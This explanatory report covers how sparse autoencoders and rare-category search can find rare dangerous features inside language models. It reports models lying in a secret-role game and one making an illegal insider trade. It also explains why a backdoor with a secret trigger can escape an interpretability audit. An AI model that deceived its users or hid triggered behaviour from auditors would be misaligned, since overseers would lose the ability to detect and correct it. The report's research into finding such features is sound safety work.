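# Finding rare but dangerous features inside language models: search strategies compared

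## What is a rare dangerous feature, and what exactly is being searched?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. In doing so, it computes long lists of numbers, which interpretability researchers study to learn which concepts the model represents and how they affect its output. A few of these concepts matter for safety. For example, a model may represent how to produce a biological weapon or mislead a user, and the part of the model that represents such a concept may almost never be active.

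Three lines of work are relevant to finding those parts among millions of others. Computer scientists have designed algorithms for rare category detection, which means finding at least one example of every small class in a dataset with as few human judgements as possible. Astronomers search sky surveys for objects nobody expected. Investigators, human or AI, probe language models directly. Most of the evidence for the algorithms and the astronomers' methods comes from other kinds of data, so the case for using them on language models rests largely on analogy.

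### Features as directions

At each layer of a model, every token has its own list of numbers, its activations. A feature is a direction in the space of those lists that stands for one concept or property. The idea that models represent concepts this way is the linear representation hypothesis, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write as

$$h(x) \approx \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$$

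The list of activations $h(x)$ for an input $x$ is a sum of scaled directions, $h(x) = \sum_j \rho_j(x)\, w_j$, where $w_j$ is the direction for property $j$ and $\rho_j(x)$ measures how strongly that property is present in the input.

A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can represent more than $m$ features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Shi and colleagues work through a small example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative readings to zero then recovers all three feature values exactly. But if all three features are equally active, their directions sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that state from one in which no features are active.

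Superposition works when features are seldom active together. Two features can share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each is active independently on one token in a thousand, both are active on one token in a million. A model can store rare features this way with little interference, but this sharing also makes them hard to find, because no single number in the list belongs to a single concept.

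### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for pulling the directions apart is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a very large set. Each unit is a latent, and the full set of latents is the dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the company Anthropic, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The encoder computes how strongly each latent fires:

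$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

The vector $\mathbf{x}$ holds the model's activations for one token. $\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i}$ is a list of weights belonging to latent $i$, $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$ is a constant that shifts the point at which the latent starts to fire, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

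$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{c}$$

$F$ is the number of latents, $\mathbf{c}$ is a constant offset, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds when it fires. That direction is the candidate for a feature. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\left[\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert_2\right]$$

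$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ means the average over tokens. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second term penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each $f_i$ is multiplied by the length of its decoder direction because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the directions to match.

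*A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without a sparsity penalty, the network can reproduce its input without separating anything, while too high a penalty throws information away. A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest latents for each token. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Searching the dictionary cannot find whatever is in the unexplained remainder.

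Many papers call the latents themselves "features". Using separate terms is safer in a search, because a latent learned by the autoencoder can be a poor copy of a feature in the model.

In evaluations where the researcher names a concept beforehand and wants to detect or insert it, simpler methods have often beaten sparse autoencoders. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) accept those results in *Position*, which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, but they point out that the simpler methods need the concept as an input. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary includes concepts that nobody named beforehand. A search for unforeseen dangers needs this property, so dictionaries are the main object of search here.

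### How latents get their labels

A latent initially has a number but no name. Labeling it requires looking at the texts on which it fires and working out what they have in common. Because there are millions of latents, another language model does this and writes what is called an automated label.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran the dictionary over 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they showed a language model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each on which the latent had fired, and asked for a short description to use as its label. They put the cost at about 200 US dollars per million latents. To score a label, they had a second language model read it and guess which excerpts in a mixed set make the latent fire. Labels based only on the strongest firings tend to be too narrow, while labels based on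 the whole range of firing strengths can be too broad to capture what the latent responds to.

Templeton and colleagues checked specificity with a rubric from 0 to 3, where 0 means the concept is irrelevant to the text and 3 means the latent cleanly identifies it. The latents they tested scored well when they fired strongly and worse when they fired weakly.

A dangerous-sounding label may belong to a latent that represents nothing in particular. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers examined a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Each researcher judged a small sample by hand, and a classifier extended the judgements to the rest. Only 45 to 51% of the latents came out as well explained, though that figure is rough because the extended judgements agreed poorly with a more careful reference set. More worrying for a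 search, a rule that relied on automated scores alone passed 58% of the reference-set latents with no coherent pattern as well explained.

A latent can also fail to fire on text that fits its label, so one labelled "harmful requests" may miss many harmful requests. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) generated new texts similar to those on which a latent fires and counted how often it fired again. Of 1,347 latents with high label scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The test only covered latents with at least 15 examples of firing in 2 million tokens, so it left out the rarest latents, which are the ones this report is about.

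### Three kinds of rarity

"Rare" can mean that a concept seldom comes up in text. Concept frequencies are very uneven. *SynthSAEBench (2026)*, a benchmark of artificial data for sparse autoencoders, gives its features a power-law distribution by default because concepts in natural data follow one. It also warns that very rare features are difficult to learn. A rare enough concept may get no latent at all.

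"Rare" can also describe how seldom a latent fires. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens and 15% never fired. When they switched to a corpus closer to the dictionary's training text, the figures fell to 15% and 1%. How often a latent fires therefore depends on the corpus. The training text for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contained none of the chat format in which people use the model, yet some latents fired on many kinds of prompts in that format. A dangerous latent that rarely fires on web text may therefore be overlooked even though it fires often in deployment.

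The same problem affects the line between alive and dead latents. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 12 million latents were alive in their largest dictionary, roughly a third of the total. A latent that fires about once in 100 million tokens has less than a one in ten chance of firing in such a sample. Most dead latents are probably failures of training, but *Llama Scope (2024)*, which presents a set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, describes its inactive latents as a mixture of such failures and "ultra-rare features". Discarding dead latents before a search may therefore remove some of the rare features it is meant to find.

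Finally, dangerous latents may be few in the dictionary, however often each one fires. A latent for betrayal may fire often, because betrayal is common in novels and news. But it would still be one of the few latents a safety team cares about, among millions for place names, punctuation and programming syntax. This scarcity largely determines how many latents a search must examine to find a dangerous one.

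### Knowledge of a danger and dangerous conduct

A latent that fires on text about lying shows that the model represents lying. Almost any model trained on human writing will have one. Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking, treacherous turns and biological weapons, but they warn against reading much into the existence of these latents, because a model can represent lying, and even be able to lie, without actually lying. They also found that a latent for AI escaping human control and threatening humanity fires when a user asks the model about itself. They say this does not imply malicious goals. The model may use the concept of harmful AI to explain that it is trained to be harmless.

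A search for misalignment needs to find features whose activity makes dangerous output more likely when the model runs normally. In a search for misuse, a feature can be relevant just because it represents dangerous knowledge. If a latent for weapons production fires during a conversation, that is a reason to look at the conversation, whether or not the latent affects the output. Researchers therefore need to define "dangerous" before counting dangerous features.

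A preliminary experiment suggests that a latent's label can be a poor guide to its role in a model's behaviour. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models in a game that a player wins by lying about a secret role, and every model lied at least once. In the dictionaries examined, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" rarely fired during the lies, although one for secrecy fired reliably. Turning more than 100 deception-related latents up or down did not stop the lying. The samples were small, and lying is ordinary play in such a game, so latents that represent deception as wrongdoing might not be expected to fire. Even so, searching the labels for "deception" would have turned up the wrong latents for this behaviour.

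A single latent can fall on both sides of this distinction. The Claude 3 Sonnet latent for security vulnerabilities fires both on discussions of insecure code and on insecure code itself, and when the researchers forced it to a high value, the model wrote code with a security vulnerability. Forcing a latent shows that it can produce the behavior, but not that it does so without intervention. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from "some decoder can read it from the activations" up to causal use and a full account of the mechanism. An automated label is based on where a latent fires, so it supports a claim near the bottom of that scale. Steering and ablation, which change a feature's activity and record the effect on the output, support higher-level claims.

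### What a search can rank

Search algorithms rank items, and a language model offers at least three sorts.

| The search ranks | One item | A class | A find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | One unit of the dictionary, with its label and excerpts | Latents concerning the same danger | A candidate direction to test for its effect on conduct |
| Activations | The pattern of firing latents at one token | Tokens with similar patterns | A moment in a text that deserves reading |
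| Transcripts | One whole conversation or document | Conversations showing the same conduct | An episode of conduct, with no latent yet to explain it |

The effect of rarity depends on whether the search ranks latents or tokens. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens takes up one row in a ranking of latents, like any other, so its rarity does no harm as long as the latent exists and has enough excerpts for a label. In a ranking of tokens, only one item in 10 million would show it firing. If each transcript is 1,000 tokens long, that is about one transcript in 10,000.

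The latents in a class also change with dictionary size, because larger dictionaries split concepts. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. A class may therefore contain a dozen latents if people often talk about the danger, but only one if the danger is obscure.

Transcripts are closest to the behaviour that a safety team wants to know about. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders (2025)* uses latents to analyse whole documents, and labels each latent by comparing ten documents on which it fires with ten on which it does not. However, a difference between transcripts may not reveal its cause. DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a model 149 prompts about insider trading and found that average latent activity separated the runs in which it made the trade from those in which it refused. The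 latents that separated them best had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data", which describe the subject matter of trading and don't identify a disposition to break the law.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

Recall and precision measure how well a search did. Recall is the share of all the dangerous features present that the search finds, and precision is the share of flagged candidates that prove dangerous. When dangerous features are rare, a search with very high recall usually has very low precision.

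In an invented example, a dictionary has 12 million alive latents, of which 1,200 (one in 10,000) are dangerous. A language model grades every latent from its label and excerpts. It flags 95% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity).

- Dangerous latents flagged: 95% of 1,200, or 1,140.
- Harmless latents flagged: 1% of 11,998,800, or about 119,990.
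- Total flagged: about 121,130.
- Precision: 1,140 out of 121,130, or 0.94%.

Recall is 95%, but more than 99% of the flags are false. Kim and colleagues found that experts took between half a minute and just over a minute to make each judgement about a latent. At one minute each, checking the flagged latents would take one person about 2,000 hours, or a working year. Deciding whether a latent is dangerous probably takes longer than deciding whether its label fits.

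Making the grader slightly better hardly helps, because specificity would have to rise from 99% to about 99.99% for half of the flags to be correct. Adding a second grader with the same error rates would bring precision to 47% and recall to 90%, but only if the two graders made mistakes independently. Two language models reading the same misleading excerpts are likely to make the same mistakes.

The other option is to narrow the set of latents before grading. *SAFER (2025)*, a method for studying reward models (the models that score answers during training), first selects latents whose activity differs strongly between the preferred and rejected answers in a safety dataset. It then uses GPT-4o to rate their relevance to safety and keeps those with the top score of 5. Suppose such a filter cut the invented dictionary to 12,000 latents and kept 600 of the dangerous ones. The same grader would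 flag 570 dangerous latents and 114 harmless ones. Precision would rise to 83%, but recall over the whole dictionary would fall to under 48%, because the filter would remove the half of the dangerous latents that represent dangers missing from the safety dataset.

Recall also depends on whether one counts latents or dangers. If a common danger has twelve latents and the grader's errors are independent, the grader will almost certainly catch at least one of them, which may be enough to alert an analyst. A danger with a single latent has a 5% chance of being missed. We know the total of 1,200 only because the example is invented. Nobody knows the total for a real model, so researchers who want to measure recall train test models with a planted behaviour, a hidden habit they already know is there. A danger with no latent in the dictionary would not be counted.

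## Does the dictionary contain the rare feature at all?

A search over a dictionary's latents can find a dangerous feature only if the dictionary has a latent for it. The search's recall is therefore the share of the model's dangerous features that the dictionary contains, multiplied by the share of those that the search finds. The grader in the invented example caught 95% of the dangerous latents. If the dictionary contained only 60% of the model's dangerous features, overall recall would be 57%, and a perfect grader would raise it only to 60%.

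### What the largest dictionary lacked

The figure of 60% comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues wanted to know whether their dictionaries had a latent for every member of a family of concepts, and tested this in three steps:

1. They gave the model a short prompt ending in the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token.
2. They took the five latents that fired most strongly and had Claude 3 Sonnet write a label for each.
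3. A human rater judged whether any label named the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to.

The rater was fairly strict. A label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one that said "especially" Feynman just passed.

The model could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. In the dictionary of 34 million latents, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The test may undercount a little, since a borough's latent could rank sixth, just below the cutoff, or have a poor label. But a safety team is looking for things much rarer than London boroughs.

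To see what decides whether a concept gets a latent, the researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in a stand-in for the training text. Elements that the text often mentions almost always had a latent, and those it rarely mentions did not. For each dictionary there was a frequency above which a concept was more likely than not to have its own latent, and it was slightly below one over the number of alive latents:

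$$p_{50} \lesssim \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Alive latents | One over the number alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million | once in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million | once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million | once in 12 million tokens |

Rescaling the frequencies by the number of alive latents made the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincide in a single S-shape. The threshold is therefore gradual, and some concepts below it have latents.

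Frequency matters because training minimizes the average loss over tokens. A concept that appears on one token in a billion affects a billionth of that average, so a latent assigned to it improves the loss far less than one assigned to a common concept. For the same reason, a good reconstruction score is almost no evidence that the dictionary has a latent for a rare concept.

### A billion latents for one concept in a billion tokens

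Templeton and colleagues extend the rule to rarer concepts. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, they expect that a dictionary would need about a billion alive latents to have one that uniquely represents it. Their largest dictionary had about one eighty-third as many alive latents. If two-thirds of latents still died in training, the full dictionary would need about three billion.

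The training data would have to grow too. If the autoencoder must see each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the amount of data rises in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so it would rise with the square of the number of latents. Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion would take about 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000, times as much compute. This is a long extrapolation from three dictionaries of one model, all tested on concepts with one-word names. Better training methods could reduce the compute needed, but they seem unlikely to reduce it by a factor of thousands.

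A concept without a latent of its own may still be represented in the dictionary by a combination of latents. The researchers give the example of New York City, which latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify. Similarly, a dangerous request might activate one latent for toxic chemicals and another for step-by-step instructions. The dictionary would then contain the information, but a search that ranks latents one at a time would find no single latent for the danger.

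In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that groups of latents from image models consistently matched attributes people had marked in pictures, such as a bird's striped belly, better than the best single latent did. To build a group, their procedure picks the latent that best fits the marked pictures, sets aside the pictures it covers, picks another latent for the rest, and stops when the fit no longer improves. This requires pictures already marked with the attribute, so the language-model equivalent would only help with a danger that someone has already named and collected examples of.

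It is also unclear which training data determines the threshold, because the dictionaries were trained on text that closely resembled Claude 3 Sonnet's own training data. A concept may lack a latent because it was too rare in the autoencoder's data, or because it was too rare in the model's data for the model to form a clean feature. If the autoencoder's data is the bottleneck, training it on more text containing the concept would take less compute than expanding the dictionary to a billion latents.

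### Specialised dictionaries

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried that remedy in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They made specialised sparse autoencoders by training ordinary ones further on text from a single field, where concepts that are rare in general text are common.

The method starts with a small sample of text from the field, called seed data, which for physics was 9,200 tokens. A retrieval program then searches a large general corpus for similar text. The preferred technique is dense retrieval, in which a neural network turns each document into a list of numbers and the program keeps the documents whose lists point in nearly the same direction as those of the seed data. Unlike a keyword search, this can find a relevant document that shares few words with the seed. The physics search retrieved 13.9 million tokens, which were used to fine-tune (train further) an existing dictionary of 16,384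 latents for the small model Gemma 2B.

Fine-tuning on physics text still favours the common concepts of physics. To counter this, the researchers also tried replacing the average loss with a tilted loss:

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t\,L_i}\right)$$

$L_i$ is the usual sparse autoencoder loss on example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples in the batch, and $t$ is the tilt. As $t$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the ordinary average. As $t$ grows, it approaches the largest single loss in the batch. Its gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, shows why:

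$$\nabla \tilde{L}(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\,t L_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\,t L_j}}\,\nabla L_i$$

In a batch of four examples with losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, the ordinary average is 2 and each example has a quarter of the influence on training. With a tilt of 1, the loss is about 3.7 and the badly reconstructed example has 95% of the influence. If it is badly reconstructed because it contains a rare concept, training will now focus on that concept. But the example may instead be garbled text, which gets the same weight if its loss is the same.

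In the physics test, the researchers substituted each dictionary's reconstruction for the model's own activations and measured how well the model still predicted physics text. At the same sparsity, dictionaries fine-tuned on retrieved text did better than one fine-tuned on the whole general corpus, and dense retrieval did better than keyword retrieval. To check for rare concepts, the researchers counted an output token as covered if it was among the ten tokens that at least one latent promoted most. Dense retrieval covered a much higher share of the rare tokens than the general corpus did, and tilting the loss more raised the share further. A repeat on toxic text gave similar results. However, the tilted loss makes latents fire more broadly and give less precise control over single concepts, and it can make training unstable.

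The most quoted result is a gain of 12.5 percentage points from using a specialised dictionary instead of a general one on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it could succeed by using gender. They then ablated the latents through which gender influenced its answers and tested it on all four combinations of gender and profession. Accuracy on the worst group was 24.4% for the original classifier, 76.0% after ablation with the general dictionary, and 88.5% with the specialised one. When they retrained the classifier after the ablation, the two dictionaries gave almost the same accuracy, at 89.0% and 89.5%.

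None of these experiments tests a search for dangerous features. Gender is one of the most common concepts in biographies, and the researchers used labelled examples to choose which latents to ablate. The physics and toxicity tests count rare tokens, but a dangerous concept, such as misleading an evaluator, can be expressed entirely in ordinary words. Muhamed and colleagues list AI safety among the settings where they still want to evaluate the method. The biggest limitation is that the method needs seed data, so it can be used only when someone already suspects a danger and has some text about it. In those cases, such as a search for features related to a particular class of pathogen, it looks like a sensible way to raise the cap on recall with a small fraction of the compute that a larger dictionary would need.

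### Splitting and absorption

Even when the dictionary has room for a concept, the latent for it may cover less than its label suggests. One reason is feature splitting, as when the single San Francisco latent became eleven in the largest dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple case in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on tokens starting with "l" and another on tokens starting with "L". This kind of splitting is mostly harmless, because both latents have recognisable labels and a search that finds one will probably lead to the other.

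Feature absorption, which the same researchers named, is harder to notice. They found a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short". A latent specific to "short" fires instead, and its direction includes a component for "starts with S". Ablating the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but ablating it had little effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component. The model was therefore using the information that "short" starts with S, even though the latent with that label did not fire.

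The sparsity penalty causes this whenever one concept implies another. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and that both features are active with strength 1 on the word "short". A dictionary with a separate latent for each feature fires both latents and has a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the dictionary instead merges both directions into its "short" latent, only that latent fires. Its direction has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$ for the same reconstruction. On other words starting with S, the penalties are equal, so training favours the merged version. In an artificial dataset with four known features, Chanin and colleagues got perfect recovery when the features occurred independently, but absorption appeared as soon as they made one feature occur only when another was present.

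To measure absorption in real models, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a named concept directly from the model's activations. They then looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the concept's main latents fired, and checked by ablation whether some other latent was carrying the information:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{tokens with absorption}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

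The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it counts only cases where a single latent had taken over completely. Absorption appeared in every dictionary tested, several hundred in all, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. This complicates the search for rare features, because using a wider dictionary is the obvious way to reach rarer concepts.

All these measurements concern spelling. If the same thing happens with dangerous concepts, a latent labelled "deception" could fail to fire on, for example, fake invoices, because a latent for invoices has absorbed that kind of deception. An analyst who monitored only the deception latent would miss it. Someone ranking the whole dictionary might still find the invoice latent, but its label would probably mention invoices and not deception.

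### Training the dictionary again

The features a dictionary contains also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of dictionaries on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of the two dictionaries to maximize total similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions). The two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents for Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had 131,000 latents.

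The latents that fired least often tended to have no counterpart in the other dictionary, which makes a search for rare features harder. Many of these unshared latents were intelligible. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in the other dictionary was unrelated to law.

One response is to train several dictionaries and search them all. If a given dangerous feature got a latent in 30% of training runs, independently each time, five runs would have an 83% chance of including it at least once. But the analyst would also have more latents to read. With nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, each containing about 33,000 latents, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Pooling them would give more than 100,000 latents that occur only once, plus the shared ones, which is over three times as many as in one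 dictionary. Nobody has measured how many additional dangerous features such a pool contains.

Dictionaries trained with the older ReLU design and sparsity penalty overlapped more than TopK ones. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with dictionary width. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at both sizes. A team that stopped training once reconstruction looked good could therefore end up with latents that mostly differ from the reference's.

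Researchers have since disputed how much the instability matters, and Ghosh and colleagues describe two replies. Lan and colleagues found that dictionaries with different latents still span similar spaces, even across different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and fall into groups that do recur from run to run, as though the dictionaries used different axes for the same small region. These findings are reassuring for anyone who wants an overall description of the model, but less so for a search. A rare dangerous feature would also contribute little to average reconstruction, and an analyst reads individual latents and their labels, which do change.

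A more optimistic reply comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's activations really are sums of a fixed set of basic features, and prove that a dictionary of suitable sparsity then recovers the most common ones first, with larger dictionaries recovering more. In their theorem, a dictionary with $m$ latents is certain to recover feature $i$ if

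$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, the $M$ features are in order from most to least common, and $C$ is a constant. In words, a feature must be common compared with everything that doesn't fit in the dictionary put together. The condition is stricter than it needs to be, and in simulations the dictionaries recovered many more features than it guarantees.

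They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of 4,096 latents had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. Some broad latents disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries, as splitting would predict, but came back in the largest. In the example they examined most closely, the latent no longer disappeared when they let more latents fire per input, which suggests that too strict a sparsity setting causes much of the splitting.

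These results can be reconciled with those of Paulo and Belrose, because the latents that persist tend to be common, and both studies find that rarer latents are less dependable. If the theory also holds for the internal activations of language models that generate text, dictionaries will become more stable as they grow, but the rarest features will still be the last to appear.

Even a stable dictionary would not determine which latents fire. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that two encoders can share one dictionary and reconstruct the activations equally well while firing different latents on the same input. On Pythia 160M, the matched directions of two standard TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.81, but the sets of latents firing on a given token overlapped by only 40%. Allowing latents to take negative values raised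 the overlap to 63% but made reconstruction slightly worse. The results of any search that ranks latents by when or how strongly they fire therefore depend partly on randomness in the training run.

### Hidden triggers

The extreme case is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained a model to show only when the input contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase. The features that detect the trigger may not activate on any text the analyst has.

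More text helps if the feature is only rare. If a feature is active on one token in a billion, the analyst needs about 3 billion tokens for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and about 40 billion to collect the 40 excerpts that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues used for each label. If the trigger is secret and absent from the corpus, more text from that corpus won't help. The autoencoder would probably not learn a latent for the trigger, since it would have no examples to learn from. Even if such a latent existed, it would never fire on the corpus, so it would have no excerpts or label and would look just like a dead latent. A ranking based on activity could not place it above the millions of other latents that never fire.

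Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied this using a harmless backdoor in Gaperon, a family of English-French models. Gaperon's developers had trained the models to switch from English into French or German after a fixed sequence of three Latin-sounding words. The researchers trained dictionaries on text in which about 0.02%, about 1% or none of the examples contained triggers. They scored each latent by how well its firing separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and translation requests, using F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only when both are perfect.

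The share of triggered examples made a large difference. In the 8-billion-parameter model, at layer 15, the best latent for the French trigger across many training runs with different settings scored 0.95 with 0.02% triggered examples and 1.00 with 1%. With the researchers' main type of dictionary, the median run scored 0.32 with 0.02% and 1.00 with 1%, so a team that trained only one dictionary would have had poor odds of finding a good latent for the scarcer triggers. Deeper in the model, at layer 26, the best score with any type of dictionary was 0.30 with 0.02% and 0.96 with 1%. Even 0.02% is one example in 5,000, and an auditor should expect a real secret phrase to be far rarer than that.

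The dictionaries trained without triggers come closest to a blind audit. At layer 15, some of their latents still separated triggered prompts fairly well, with a best score of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. Steering with other latents made the model switch language on more than 90% of ordinary English prompts. The dictionaries therefore contained latents for the behaviour, because the model also produces French without the trigger, but they did not show how the trigger causes it. In the runs with the strongest steering, replacing the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction cut the rate of triggered switching to 16% for French and zero for German. In those runs, much of the trigger's signal was in the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

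Even this test was easier than a real audit. The researchers kept the trigger out of the dictionary's training text, but they used triggered prompts to score the latents. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger phrase could not compute those scores, and would see only latents for French and German in a model that is supposed to know French and a little German. A dangerous backdoor might be easier to spot through the latents for its behavior, since latents for sabotaging code, for example, would stand out more than latents for French. But most capable models will have such latents even without a backdoor.

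## How do rare category detection algorithms find the smallest classes?

Even if the dictionary has a latent for a danger, an analyst who reads rows at random will probably never find it among millions. Computer scientists have studied this kind of problem since the early 2000s, mostly with tables of measurements, images and chemical compounds. Their algorithms choose which item an analyst should judge next, and use each judgement to improve later choices.

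### Useful and useless anomalies

Pelleg and Moore (2004), in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, describe an astronomer with a table of objects from a sky survey. Current theories explain 99.9% of the objects. The other 0.1% are anomalies, but 99% of those have uninteresting causes such as sensor faults, which leaves one object in 100,000 that deserves telescope time.

A list of the strangest objects would be mostly junk, so Pelleg and Moore have an astronomer guide the search. A program fits a statistical model to the data and picks a small set of objects. The astronomer sorts these into classes, adding new ones as needed, and the program refits the model using the labels, then picks another set. The astronomer names a class, such as "satellite trail", rather than marking each object as interesting or boring, because people seem to find naming a class easier. A search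 scores well if the astronomer soon sees at least one member of every class, on the assumption that one example is enough to recognise the rest.

A dictionary has useless anomalies too, such as the latents with no coherent pattern that Kim and colleagues found.

### Why unlikely and ambiguous points fail

The statistical model is a mixture, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping groups called components. Each component is usually a Gaussian, a cloud of points that thins out from its centre. The density of the whole mixture at a point $x$ is

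$$p(x) = \sum_c \pi_c\, p_c(x)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of the data in component $c$ and $p_c(x)$ is that component's own density at $x$. The fitted model also gives the degree to which each component "owns" the point:

$$z_c(x) = \frac{\pi_c\, p_c(x)}{p(x)}$$

The obvious strategy of labelling the points with the lowest $p(x)$ can be slow to find a small class. Pelleg and Moore show this with 2,000 points in the shape of an X and 100 points in a small circle. With no labels, the program fits one Gaussian to each arm of the X, and one of them also covers the circle. The least likely points are at the tips of the arms, so the analyst labels 35 of those. The refitted model is hardly any better, and the next round selects more tips. The circle comes up only after the analyst has labelled all the outliers, which in a noisy dataset could use up the whole label budget.

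Another common strategy is to ask about the points whose component is most uncertain. These points lie on the borders between the model's existing components, where an undiscovered class is rarely found. On artificial data, this strategy did worse than choosing points at random. Alternating between unlikely and ambiguous points also missed the circle, because neither list included it.

### Interleave

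Ranking points by low likelihood fails partly because the total density weights each component by its share of the data, $\pi_c$. Suppose a large component holds 99.9% of the data and has a density of 0.001 at some point, while a small component holds the other 0.1% and has a density of 2 there. The large component contributes about 0.001 to the total density and the small one 0.002, so the small one accounts for two-thirds of it. The total of 0.003 may well be higher than the density at the fringes of the large component, in which case the point will be far down a list of unlikely points. But the point is very unusual for the small component, whose density at its centre is 1,000, or 500 times higher.

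Pelleg and Moore's solution, Interleave, removes the weights by looking at one component at a time:

1. Assign every point to the component that owns most of it.
2. Within each component, rank the points from the worst fit to the best.
3. Take the top point from each component's list in turn, until there are enough for a round of labelling.

They explain the ranking using the component's density, $p_c(x)$, but their exact definition uses the ownership, $z_c(x)$. They also add a uniform background component to absorb noise, and take 20 points from that component's list for every one from each of the others. They say they have no theoretical justification for the method beyond its intuitive appeal. In the example with the X, two of the points the method picked were inside the circle, and their labels were enough for the next model to classify everything correctly.

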